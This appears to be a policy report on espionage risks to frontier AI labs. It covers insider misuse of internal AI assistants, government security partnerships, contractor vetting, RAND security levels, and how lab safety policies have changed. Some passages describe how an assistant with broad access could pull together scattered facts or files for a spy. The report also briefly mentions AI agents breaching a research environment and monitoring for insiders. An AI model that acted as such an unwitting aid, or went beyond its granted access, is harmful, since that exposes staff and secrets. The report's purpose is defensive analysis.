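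Researchers run into limits like these when they move a half-trained model between data centres or send a large set of results to a partner. The software can't easily distinguish these legitimate transfers from theft, so somebody has to approve exceptions, and a spy will try to get his own transfer approved.

### When an AI assistant does the searching

Many companies now give staff an AI assistant that can search internal documents, calendars and chat messages and write answers to questions asked in ordinary language. These assistants save honest employees a great deal of time, and would help a dishonest one find information just as quickly.

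Prosecutors say Alfozan asked an internal tool about Humain and the Saudi communications ministry. According to Antena 3, the tool was OpenAI's own Codex. He allegedly looked for information about a visit that ministry officials made to OpenAI's offices on 9 September. Afterwards he allegedly tried to find out more about the meeting, including internal discussion of it, such as Slack messages.

Reuters, also citing a court filing, reported that he used an AI tool for staff to find documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to learn which OpenAI officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. The Los Angeles Times adds that his searches for meeting rooms included the places where the company met outside partners. It is therefore well established that prosecutors allege this, but no jury has heard the allegation yet.

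The reports describe what he asked Codex but not what it answered, so it is unclear whether it gave him anything he could not have opened himself. That depends on how a company sets up its assistant. Some assistants search with the permissions of the person asking. Others have their own account with wider access, and may summarize a file for a junior engineer who is not allowed to read it. The second arrangement is plainly a mistake, and a company can fix it.

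The first arrangement is harder to deal with because nothing has gone wrong. Most employees of a large company can open thousands of documents they have never heard of. A folder shared too widely three years ago did little harm while nobody knew it was there. An intruder who has a stolen login for eight hours and reads one document a minute gets through 480. If the company has a million documents, he will probably find nothing important unless he can ask an assistant where the important ones are.

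An assistant can also combine facts that are harmless separately. A calendar might show that an executive is busy on Tuesday, a travel booking that a minister's delegation lands on Monday, and a room list that one boardroom seats the right number of people. Each of these may be open to all staff for good reasons, but a spy who has all three can work out where to put a microphone.

A company could keep the assistant away from executives' calendars and talks with governments, but every source it removes makes the tool less useful to everyone else. The company loses less in the long run by cleaning up old permissions. OpenAI uses AI models to search its own systems for excessive permissions and unintended connections between systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). A security team can use a model to find forgotten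 folders before a spy does, but this only helps if somebody then closes off access to them.

Assistants do help defenders in one way, because users type out what they are looking for. If a log shows that an engineer opened a travel schedule, he can say he clicked on it by accident. A typed question about which executives will meet a Saudi minister is much harder to explain away. Prosecutors are now using such questions against Alfozan, but the questions would have been more useful to OpenAI in September, while the meetings were still going on. To catch them in time, a company would have to review its employees' questions as they ask them. Employees who know this will be more careful about what they type, including those who only want to ask whether their employer is breaking the law.

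## What help do AI companies get from governments?

An AI company can lock its meeting rooms and log its employees' searches, but it needs a government to check applicants against an intelligence agency's files, tap a suspected spy's phone or arrest anyone. Since June 2026 the United States has offered AI companies some of this help on a voluntary basis, but it is unclear how much they have received.

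### The offer in NSPM-11

On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Most of it is about getting AI to soldiers and intelligence analysts faster, but section 4(c) is about protecting the companies that build AI. That section gave the heads of the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency (NSA), along with the director of national intelligence, 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps protect military networks.

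Partnerships between governments and AI companies may include threat intelligence, such as warnings about which hackers are targeting a company, and joint exercises in which staff from both attack AI systems to find weaknesses. Agencies may also help vet personnel, protect data centres and do security research that companies can't do alone. They may offer the kind of technical support they give defence suppliers. The NSA, for example, gives companies with Pentagon contracts free services, including scans for weaknesses in systems exposed to the internet and a filter that blocks connections to known malicious sites.

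Government threat intelligence and vetting would help labs most against human spies, because labs cannot buy equivalents from private firms. A firm like Strider can search Chinese company registers for an applicant's name, but only an intelligence agency is likely to have intercepted a foreign officer's message mentioning the applicant. The agency may still not tell the lab, since rejecting the applicant could reveal to the officer that someone is reading his messages.

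The agencies can choose which kinds of help to provide, and the memorandum gives no company a right to any of them. Companies can also decline the help, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). Section 4(c) does not give the FBI a role, although the FBI investigates spying inside the United States and would be more useful than the NSA to an engineer who meets a suspicious stranger at a gym.

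The 120 days ran out on 3 October, and it is unclear what the agencies had delivered by then. On 8 September the NSA (2026), the FBI and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency published an advisory about Chinese companies distilling American models, a threat mentioned in section 4(c). But the advisory was public, so it doesn't show that the agencies were working closely with any lab. Two months after the deadline, IANS described the instruction to build partnerships without mentioning any that had resulted. That omission is only weak evidence of failure, because agencies would share intelligence and vet staff in private.

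More is public about joint testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May and had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models by then, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). An executive order in June called for another voluntary programme, this one to test models' hacking abilities. The administration had finished designing it by early August, according to *White House Finalizes Voluntary AI Cybersecurity Testing Framework* (PYMNTS, 2026). The NSA has a key role in the programme and wants access to "all" models, but the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

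These programmes mainly test what a model could do for an attacker rather than whether an attacker could steal it. They may make theft a little easier, because companies often give CAISI's evaluators versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, which a foreign intelligence service would also want. A company that takes part therefore has to trust the government's security as well as its own.

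### Prosecutors and task forces

In 2023 the Justice and Commerce Departments created the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to keep sensitive technology, including AI, from hostile states. It brought together the FBI, Homeland Security Investigations and 14 federal prosecutors' offices, according to STL.News' *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force*. MeriTalk's *Justice, Commerce Security Leaders to Head New Tech Strike Force* reports that its tasks included prosecuting export law violations, working with companies and strengthening links with the intelligence agencies. The Justice Department said in 2024 that it had coordinated its action against Linwei Ding through the strike force.

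By the end of 2024 the strike force had brought charges in 25 criminal cases. The Trump administration later disbanded it, six people told the New York Times. A White House official told the newspaper that the administration had taken "a series of enforcement, counterintelligence and policy actions" to protect American technology, IANS reports. The official didn't dispute the disbanding in that reply, and six is a lot of sources for an anonymous claim, so the claim is probably true.

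The administration disbanded a standing group in which prosecutors, FBI agents and export officials worked together. It did not repeal any law, so the FBI can still investigate spies and prosecutors can still charge them, as they did this autumn with Igor D'iu, who has pleaded not guilty. It is hard to say how much losing the group matters to AI labs, because the 25 cases were not all about AI and some would have reached court anyway.

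On 5 November the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, named after the president's preferred term for AI. Its founding memo gives it six functions, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. It organises the department's criminal and civil AI cases, sorts out overlapping investigations and recommends which cases deserve priority. It also deals with other agencies, absorbs an earlier AI task force, and writes guidance for prosecutors and advises on legislation. If the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it when they open an AI-related investigation and before they bring charges. They can skip this in an emergency, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*.

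This could help a prosecutor in San Francisco learn that a colleague in New York is investigating the same suspect. But the task force can't fully replace the strike force. Its members all come from the Justice Department, so it lacks the Commerce officials who enforce export controls. It also has to deal with fraud and civil lawsuits as well as foreign states.

The similarly named Super Intelligence Force is a separate body that advises the president and has no reported power to charge anyone. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter reportedly includes the question of whether the law should require labs to tell the government about security breaches. The force has 120 days to report, which would be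 about 1 February 2027 if the count began when Trump announced it on 4 October.

Clayton said after the first meeting that AI companies faced state-sponsored espionage, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. The force set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that it lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. She has a point, because a president can close such a body as easily as he created it.

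### Advice from the Five Eyes

The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence. In October 2023 the heads of their domestic security services launched five principles called Secure Innovation. Secure Innovation advises technology companies to know the threats they face and to secure their business environment, products, partnerships and growth. For a founder, this means putting a board member in charge of security, listing the company's most valuable assets, and finding out who is behind an investor before taking the money.

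Britain's security services also run a campaign, Think Before You Link, that teaches people to recognise fake recruiters on professional networking sites. Under a 2021 law, an investor who wants more than a quarter of a British company that does certain kinds of AI work must first notify the government, and ministers can block the deal. The law helps protect a start-up's secrets even if its founder badly needs money, but it doesn't address employees who sell them.

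A start-up with 20 employees can follow the Secure Innovation advice immediately and for free. A frontier lab has presumably done most of it already, and needs information about particular applicants, investors and hackers that a public booklet can't include. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so any information MI5 shares with it privately may be more useful to it than anything the Five Eyes publish.

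### An AI researcher and a defence contractor

The Pentagon's suppliers get more help than AI labs, but their staff accept more duties. A cleared contractor is an employee of a private company whom the government has approved to see classified information. Employees can't apply on their own, because their company must need them to have access for government work. They normally have to be US citizens.

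| | Cleared contractor | AI researcher without a clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Background investigation | The government investigates him and keeps checking records afterwards | The employer checks what it can |
| Foreign travel | He must report personal trips to the government | He has no general duty to tell the government |
| Foreign contacts | He must report suspected spies and close, continuing relationships with foreigners | He reports them only if his employer's rules require it |
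| Facility inspection | The government inspects sites that handle classified work | The government does not routinely inspect the office for spies |
| Penalties | He can lose his clearance for not reporting, and go to prison for leaking | He can lose his job for breaking company rules, and go to prison for stealing trade secrets |

The investigation of the contractor begins with a long questionnaire about his relatives, jobs, debts and foreign contacts. Lying on it is a crime. Investigators check the answers against records and, for a top-secret clearance, interview people who know him. Automated checks then look for new problems, such as an arrest. A lab can ask an applicant many of the same questions, but it can't search the government's files to check his answers.

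If the contractor and the researcher each spend two weeks in Istanbul, the contractor has to report the trip before he leaves. He also has to report any relationship he starts with a Turkish woman there if it continues. The researcher doesn't have to tell the government about either, even if he knows a training method worth more to a foreign state than anything the contractor has seen.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency inspects a contractor's workplace and can suspend the company's clearance, which puts its classified contracts at risk, so managers have a reason to take it seriously when an employee fails to report a trip. An AI lab faces these inspections only where it does classified work, and state laws on AI developers' security mostly bind the company rather than its researchers.

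The penalties for contractors and researchers differ most in cases of carelessness. A contractor who forgets to report a trip is unlikely to go to prison, but he may lose the clearance his job requires. Trade-secret theft requires intent, so a researcher who describes an unpublished method to a charming stranger probably hasn't committed a crime, though his employer may fire him.

The law bars lab staff from stealing trade secrets, secretly acting as agents of a foreign government or showing export-controlled technology to certain foreign colleagues without a licence. Their contracts also oblige them to keep secrets. But no general federal rule requires researchers to report approaches by foreign officials. Researchers with a security clearance at a lab that does classified work have the reporting duties of cleared contractor staff, but their clearance does not make the lab's own training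 methods classified.

Copying the contractor system would not stop every insider. Edward Snowden was a cleared contractor when he took a huge number of NSA files in 2013. The reporting rules are still useful, because a security officer can compare one employee's odd encounter with reports from other companies, while an AI lab usually sees only its own reports.

### What the witnesses asked Congress for

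In his testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, Feith proposed something between the two systems. He says a company crosses a "counterintelligence threshold" when its technology becomes important enough for a foreign service to want it. A start-up can cross it within months, for example when a prototype suddenly works, before anyone in national security has heard of the company. Officials often notice only after the company wins a defence contract or suffers a break-in.

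Feith wants the intelligence agencies, working with the FBI and several departments, to look for these companies and offer them help before then. The help would include better threat intelligence, a named counterintelligence contact, voluntary security assessments and advice on insiders and foreign investors. Companies would take on stronger obligations only if they received classified information, sensitive contracts or other access to government.

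The frontier labs have clearly crossed any such threshold, so the idea would matter most to smaller companies, such as a start-up just founded by three former OpenAI researchers. The threshold would be difficult to set, because a test based on revenue would miss that start-up, and one based on computing power would miss a company whose only asset is a clever method. Officials would have to judge what the company had invented, which its founders might not want to disclose.

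Feith proposes a lasting compact between the government and the labs. The government would provide classified threat intelligence, help with investigations and vetting, and coordinate quickly when something goes wrong. The labs would meet "serious standards" for monitoring, incident response, supplier security and access to their most sensitive systems.

Section 4(c) already contains much of the government's side of this bargain, but it requires nothing from the labs in return. The compact would need somebody to check that the labs kept their side, and a penalty if they didn't. For a lab that failed an audit, a fine or the loss of a government contract would make more sense than an end to intelligence sharing, which would leave the lab with the worst security even less protected.

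The former officials who testified at the committee's hearing on 21 July were less specific about what to do. Frank Cilluffo said the government had to rethink counterintelligence because it was no longer in full control. Ben Buchanan said AI would change how agencies detect human spies, and called for tougher action against chip smuggling. Seth Jones warned that many US states were poorly equipped to deal with Chinese spying. Defense One adds that under recent executive orders, the FBI and the intelligence agencies must protect quantum computing research, but that the White House had set up no equivalent for AI. An order modelled on the quantum ones would be easy to write and could include the FBI, which section 4(c) leaves out.

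### Why labs may not want the help

The largest labs should be able to afford background investigations. At a hypothetical $10,000 each, checking 5,000 employees would cost $50 million, for a company that spends billions on computing. Finding experienced people is harder. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has a former NSA director on its board and that Anthropic has a former CIA deputy director and a former NSA cybersecurity director among its advisers. If labs keep hiring intelligence officers at several times their government pay, the agencies will have fewer people to help companies that can't afford to hire such officers, and NSPM-11 includes no funding of its own.

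Secrecy can also make the help less useful. If the NSA sends a lab a classified warning, only employees with security clearances can read it, and they may not be able to tell the engineer who runs the affected system why she has to rebuild it. The agency can partly avoid this problem by removing information about its sources and sending only the technical details.

Companies have another complaint about the June executive order on testing. The order rules out mandatory licences for AI models, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*, but it lets the NSA decide which ones are "covered frontier models". Breaking Defense (2026) reports that Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, objected to the agency's use of a classified benchmark that companies can't see or contest. The same month, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) raised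 reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings. The government has good reasons to hide a test that hackers could learn from, but if it hides the results too, outsiders can't tell whether the programme makes anyone safer.

Government vetting could also drive away foreign researchers. The China Initiative, which ended in 2022, shows how this can happen. Roll Call's *Justice Department expands effort to tackle tech-enabled threats* (2022) reports that prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an MIT professor, with leaving Chinese affiliations out of his grant applications, then dropped the case because he had no obligation to report them. Matthew Olsen, a senior Justice Department official, said that failed prosecutions and fears of bias could create "a chilling atmosphere" for scientists. If Congress wants AI researchers to declare foreign ties, it should specify which ones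 before prosecutors charge anyone with hiding them. It should also not copy the contractors' citizenship rule, which would shut out many of the labs' best researchers.

Some labs may worry more about their own government. NSPM-11 also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz connect this to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Horowitz asks how the country would benefit from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

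Section 4(c) does not make security help conditional on giving way in such a dispute. But the Pentagon is one of the agencies offering the help, and vetting would give the government files on researchers' debts, relatives and affairs. A lab fighting the Pentagon over surveillance could reasonably hesitate to hand those over. The files would also attract foreign spies. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people, a theft American officials linked to China.

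Companies are also reluctant to report incidents. A lab that tells the government it has found a spy may later face questions from Congress, lawsuits from investors and worried customers. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that Clayton wants fuller reporting and is considering making it mandatory. He also said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." He is right, but a lab's lawyers may now advise it to say as little as possible about security failures, even those in which it was the victim.

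A legal duty to report suspected espionage would help, because a lab that reported it would no longer look worse than competitors that kept quiet. Defence contractors and universities with clearances already have to report suspicious contacts. Labs would probably report more honestly if the FBI kept the details confidential and regulators could not use a prompt report as evidence against the company that made it. The government could still publish yearly totals for AI companies, as it does for contractors.

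## Are frontier labs' security practices adequate?

Whether a lab's security is adequate depends on whom it needs to keep out. Strong passwords and prompt software updates will stop most hobbyists. A leading state that has made the lab a top priority is far harder to stop, and Anthropic, for one, does not claim to be able to stop such an attacker.

Most people who debate whether labs' security is adequate use a scale from RAND's 2024 study on securing model weights. The study sorts attacks into five classes by the people, time and money they take, and defines a security level to match each class. A lab at Security Level 3 (SL3) should be able to stop attacks in the third class and below.

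### Five classes of attacker

The figures below are RAND's upper limits for a single operation. The examples are invented.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | People, time and money | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | A hobbyist tries leaked passwords on employees' accounts |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | A freelance hacker builds a fake login page to fool one engineer |
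| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million; an insider has less money but more access | A researcher copies training code before joining a rival |
| SL4 | Leading intelligence agencies on ordinary business | 100 people, a year, $10 million | An agency befriends an engineer abroad and copies her laptop at the border |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | A state gets several agents hired and tampers with the lab's hardware before delivery |

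The classes describe individual operations, and even a powerful state can run a cheap one. If prosecutors are right about Igor D'iu, who has pleaded not guilty, Russia spent far less on watching Palantir's staff than the fourth class allows. So a lab whose security is well below SL5 can still stop many attempts by states.

RAND claims less certainty for its higher security levels. It says a lab at SL1 can "likely" stop amateurs, but only that a lab at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. SL4 is also meant to stop most, but not all, operations in its class, and the leading states can each run more than 100 of these a year. If a lab at SL4 had a 95 percent chance of stopping each operation and faced ten in a year, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one succeeded.

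The scale is based on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies. They estimated which attackers could carry out each of 38 kinds of attack, and agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about states. They also agreed that insiders were a serious risk, although only two of them specialized in insider threats. Nobody has tested the scale by attacking labs at each level and counting how many thefts succeed.

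### What the levels would mean for staff in the field

RAND's first scale covers only model weights. In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added five levels for algorithmic secrets, which matter more for staff who travel. A lab can be at different levels on the two scales. For example, it might protect its weights well enough to stop an intelligence agency, while a competent freelance hacker could still steal its algorithmic secrets.

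At level 2 for methods, a company trains its staff in security and has a careful procedure for people who leave. At level 3 it also screens new employees, watches for unusual behaviour on its systems and bans personal devices for AI research. At level 4 the rules extend to employees' private lives. Employees must follow strict rules on foreign travel, report certain relationships and work remotely only from approved fixed locations. The company also reviews what they publish.

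The advice labs reportedly give about logos, privacy screens and hotel bars belongs with the training at level 2. Some labs may have stricter rules for the few people who know the most valuable methods, but the press accounts of this advice don't describe any.

RAND's experts disagreed about whether the strictest measures are worth the cost. Some with a background in cybersecurity doubted that labs need soundproofed rooms or shielding against stray radio signals, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered such measures essential. The intelligence veterans probably know more about these attacks, but they gained their experience in organisations that don't have to release products before their competitors.

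The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, is trying to turn the top security level, SL5, into a list of requirements. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of the voluntary standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March. They want labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer contributed, although, according to the draft, contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

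The draft divides staff into five tiers by how much access they have. Staff in the third tier and above must report foreign contacts, and those in the fourth and fifth must also report their travel to the company. Staff in the fifth tier also accept restrictions on what they do after they leave. These rules are milder than RAND's top security level for methods, which includes travel bans for researchers.

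Everyone fills in a long questionnaire modelled on the one for government clearances, and the company screens them again every 13 to 18 months. It can check their answers only against sources a private firm may lawfully use. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5. This matters because it would be much easier to persuade the labs to adopt a private solution.

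### How Anthropic's promises changed

Anthropic publishes each version of its safety policy, so outsiders can follow what it has promised. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safety and security measures that kept the risk acceptable.

Anthropic applied a standard called ASL-3 to its most capable models at the time. ASL-3 is a level on the company's own scale and is different from RAND's SL3. In its report on the standard, Anthropic described the security measures as protecting model weights against attackers who do not work for a state.

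Version 2.2 also changed a footnote about insiders. According to Anthropic, the standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. The standard therefore no longer covered, for example, an employee with no special skill at hacking who agrees to copy some files out of fear after a foreign official visits his mother.

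Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect that same month, so it narrowed its promise just as it had to start keeping it, which looks bad. But if Anthropic could not reliably stop such an employee, it was right to say so, and customers and officials were better off knowing.

The policy changed much more in February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Anthropic now argues that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would take the lead.

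Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its public roadmap gives more detail about the plans.

| Attacker | ASL-3, May 2025 | Anthropic's own plans, 2026 | Its recommendation for the industry, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals and others without a state behind them | Covered | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, with no guarantee against future attackers | Precautions against theft, stricter for more dangerous models |
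| States | Outside the aim of the standard | Research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers | Roughly RAND's SL4 for the most dangerous models |
| Sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | Excluded | Keep records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour | Controls on everyone, including the chief executive, once AI can automate research |

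The 2026 policy therefore focuses more on states and insiders than ASL-3 did, but it commits Anthropic to less. The company commits to the industry recommendations only if it is confident that other relevant developers are following them too.

Anthropic's argument about competitors applies better to pausing than to security. If the company pauses and its competitors don't, the world may get dangerous models anyway. But a spy who steals Anthropic's weights has its model regardless of what competitors do. The argument applies to security only if the spy could steal an equally good model from a less careful lab, in which case Anthropic's extra guards would do little for the public.

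In its roadmap, Anthropic aims to complete a "strong majority" of a private list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. But it also considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of top research teams as early as the beginning of 2027. Models that capable, for which its policy recommends roughly SL4, could therefore arrive several months before the company has finished strengthening its defences. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by then, and it finished one, on testing its safeguards against misuse, ahead of schedule. But it postponed a deadline for its research on extreme security from May to September 2026 to work on the general improvements first.

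That research is directly relevant to the SL5 draft, which requires a network with no connection to the outside world. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and measured how much they slowed its work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had put less effort into the physical security that such a network would need.

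### What the other labs promise

Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and xAI published safety frameworks in 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so the 2025 versions show how each lab approached the problem but may no longer be in force.

Google DeepMind used RAND's scale to recommend security at around SL2 for models that could help with weapons of mass destruction or serious hacking, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. RAND puts insiders in its third class of attacker, so SL2 is not designed to stop a dishonest employee. Google's actual security may be far better than this minimum.

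xAI aimed to keep its critical information safe from a motivated attacker who does not work for a state, which leaves out every foreign intelligence service. Meta promised to limit access to its most dangerous models to a few experts and to protect those models as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. The word "commercially" gives Meta a lot of room. OpenAI listed the kinds of controls it would use, including outside audits, without tying them to a RAND level.

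### Outside assessments

Gladstone AI, which interviewed insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs in 2024 in coordination with the State Department, gave the harshest early assessment. Its founders told The Washington Times that some of the labs' views about security were "totally untethered to reality", and that security at smaller labs was far worse. Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously, and the State Department said Gladstone's assessment did not necessarily represent the government's views.

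Gladstone tells of a lab security official who was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model as good as the lab's own had appeared. The story is third-hand, from an insider who described to Gladstone a conversation between the official and somebody else. If the official did say this, he was wrong to be reassured, because a state that steals a model may keep it for its own hackers, and a company that steals a training method may need a year to build anything with it.

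Since 2024, the labs have hired former intelligence officers, closed off parts of their offices and tightened limits on who can copy model weights. But complaints have continued. Several people told Reuters this autumn that OpenAI staff had warned about security lapses for years.

Lisa Thiergart, the SL5 draft's first author, said in a talk called *Security* that researchers at AI labs sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. RAND's SL2 standard allows weights only on servers. The talk is undated and the labs may have stopped this since, but any lab that still did it would fall short of SL2, which is meant to stop one competent hacker.

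The best-known public scorecard is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI safety. For the December 2025 edition, independent experts graded eight companies on published documents and the companies' own survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI received the best grade, a C+. The index covers safety in general and has no separate grade for protection against spies. The experts also could not see how the companies' internal controls worked, so a lab that described its security well would score higher than one that kept quiet about equally good security.

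The International AI Safety Report 2026 reviews published research on AI risks and did not involve inspecting any company. The labs do pay auditors for commercial security certificates. These help customers choose a supplier by showing that a company has ordinary controls and follows them, but they do not show what would happen if an intelligence service spent a year befriending one of the company's engineers.

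### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to protect the models and their physical infrastructure adequately. A voluntary 2025 code of practice explains how to comply. Companies that sign it must decide which attackers they are defending against, and these must include insiders. They must also train staff on insider threats and run background checks on people who could access unreleased model weights.

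OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the part on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The code therefore covers vetting for some employees at most of the big labs, but it has no rules for staff travel.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from theft by insiders and outsiders. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, but the company sets its own standard, so it can lower the risk of a fine by promising less. Anthropic covers SB 53 in a separate document, and the changes to its policy do not necessarily change its legal duties.

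The European code and the California law both focus on model weights. Neither requires employers to prepare travelling researchers for friendly strangers who ask about unpublished methods.

Another RAND study looked at how governments enforce security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. It identified four things that enforcement needs: capable institutions, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties. California can penalize labs that break their own rules, but it sets no minimum level of security and has no routine inspections.

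### The case that security is inadequate

Feith told Congress that states have capabilities and intelligence that no private company can match. RAND pointed out that hackers have broken into American intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. An attack on a traveller can also be cheap. In 2024 anybody could spend $180 on a USB cable that gave the buyer full remote control of a device.

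The labs can probably afford better security, but they can't buy a government's investigative powers. If those powers are what the labs mostly lack, a national effort to reach the top level of security makes sense. Nevo, who worked on both of RAND's studies of AI security, proposes one in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

The labs are also growing so fast that careful vetting is difficult. A company that grows from 2,500 to 5,000 employees in a year has to vet 2,500 new people. If it also checks its existing staff every 18 months, the longest interval in the SL5 draft, that adds about 1,700 checks. The total is about 17 checks every working day, not counting replacements for people who leave. The company could run that many quick database searches, but it probably couldn't interview that many applicants' former colleagues and friends.

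Insider cases are another reason to doubt that the labs' security is adequate. Linwei Ding copied Google's files for more than a year before the company noticed. Feith called the case a warning and asked what the industry had learned from it. If prosecutors are right about Abdulrahman Alfozan, who has pleaded not guilty, OpenAI missed weeks of secret recording. Two cases at two companies cannot show whether detection has become faster.

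The argument about states is the strongest of these. It would hold even if a lab had vetted everyone perfectly, and the people who know most about SL5 do not believe any company could reach it soon. But it shows only that labs are unprepared for the fifth class of attacker. It is harder to say whether they can stop the fourth class, which will try far more often.

### The case that security is adequate or improving

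The new security staff and controls are real improvements. Constantin quotes OpenAI as saying that it treats the protection of its technology, data and people "as a matter of national importance". Hiring an FBI veteran is better evidence of effort than this statement, because it costs money. But a lab can work much harder on security and still fall behind if more spies are trying to get in.

Defenders of the labs can also point out that there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a foreign state stealing a frontier lab's weights. However, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. The models came from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Both companies had already given copies to outsiders, and neither leak is known to have been the work of a state.

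The absence of publicly reported thefts is weak evidence that labs are secure. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone initially sees a 30 percent chance that a state has stolen a frontier model, and an 80 percent chance that such a theft would stay secret. Hearing of no theft should lower the first estimate only to about 26 percent.

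Another argument is that labs do not have to keep secrets for very long. If a training method will be out of date in six months, a company needs to protect it for only that long, while a careful recruitment may take years. This argument works well for a thief who gets in once, but not for a spy who stays and can pass on each new method as the lab invents it. Most sophisticated intruders go unnoticed for years, according to RAND, and an employee under a foreign state's control could remain undetected for just as long.

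On the public evidence, the large labs can probably stop amateurs and many criminals. They are better protected than they were in 2024 but still have no convincing defense against an insider working for a capable state. Anthropic's 2025 footnote is unusually direct evidence of this, since companies seldom volunteer that their security isn't designed to stop a certain type of attacker.

### What a lab could publish

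A lab could disclose much more about its security than it does now without revealing the details of its defences to spies. It could start by stating which class of attacker it believes it can stop, with separate answers for its weights and its methods. Customers and legislators would learn a great deal from a statement such as "security level 3 for weights, level 2 for methods", while a foreign agency would learn little that it could not find out by trying. Publishing the levels would also embarrass the lab into raising the lower one.

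It could also publish figures about how its rules work in practice:

- how many people can copy the weights, and how many of them have had a full background check
- how long it usually takes to cut off an account after an employee reports a lost laptop
- how many suspicious approaches staff reported during the year, and how many of those happened away from the office

The lab should keep some details private, such as which behaviour sets off an alarm, which rooms guards search and when, and who has access. It could also publish its figures after a six-month delay, so that attackers could not use them to find weaknesses it had not yet fixed.

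Tests by an outside team would be more convincing than figures a lab collects about itself. The team could stage thefts, including some that begin with a friendly message to a travelling employee, and publish how many the lab caught and how quickly. It would need to stage many, because a lab that misses one theft in seven still has about a 5 percent chance of catching 20 out of 20. To rule out a miss rate of one in twenty with the same confidence, the lab would have to catch all of about 60 staged thefts. Even then, the result would apply only to attackers about as good as the team, and a state has more resources than any team a lab can hire.

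An auditor could check claims that the lab can't explain in public. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell what a "strong majority" of its private list means. An auditor who had read the list could report that the company had completed, say, 40 of 50 items, including the ten most important, without naming any of them. The auditor would need to be free to publish bad news, and the lab should not be able to switch to a more lenient auditor the following year.

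Anthropic has committed to giving independent evaluators deeper access to its models and internal information, and plans to publish a proposal on 15 December for how governments could support such access. If the evaluators also look at security, they could help assess whether the company's security is adequate. They would have to pass the same vetting as staff, because their access would make the job attractive to spies.

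Anthropic removes details from the public version of its roadmap, partly to avoid helping attackers, but it gives the full version to all of its several thousand full-time employees. A foreign service with one source among them can presumably read the full version, so the redactions may not hide much from the attackers who matter most.
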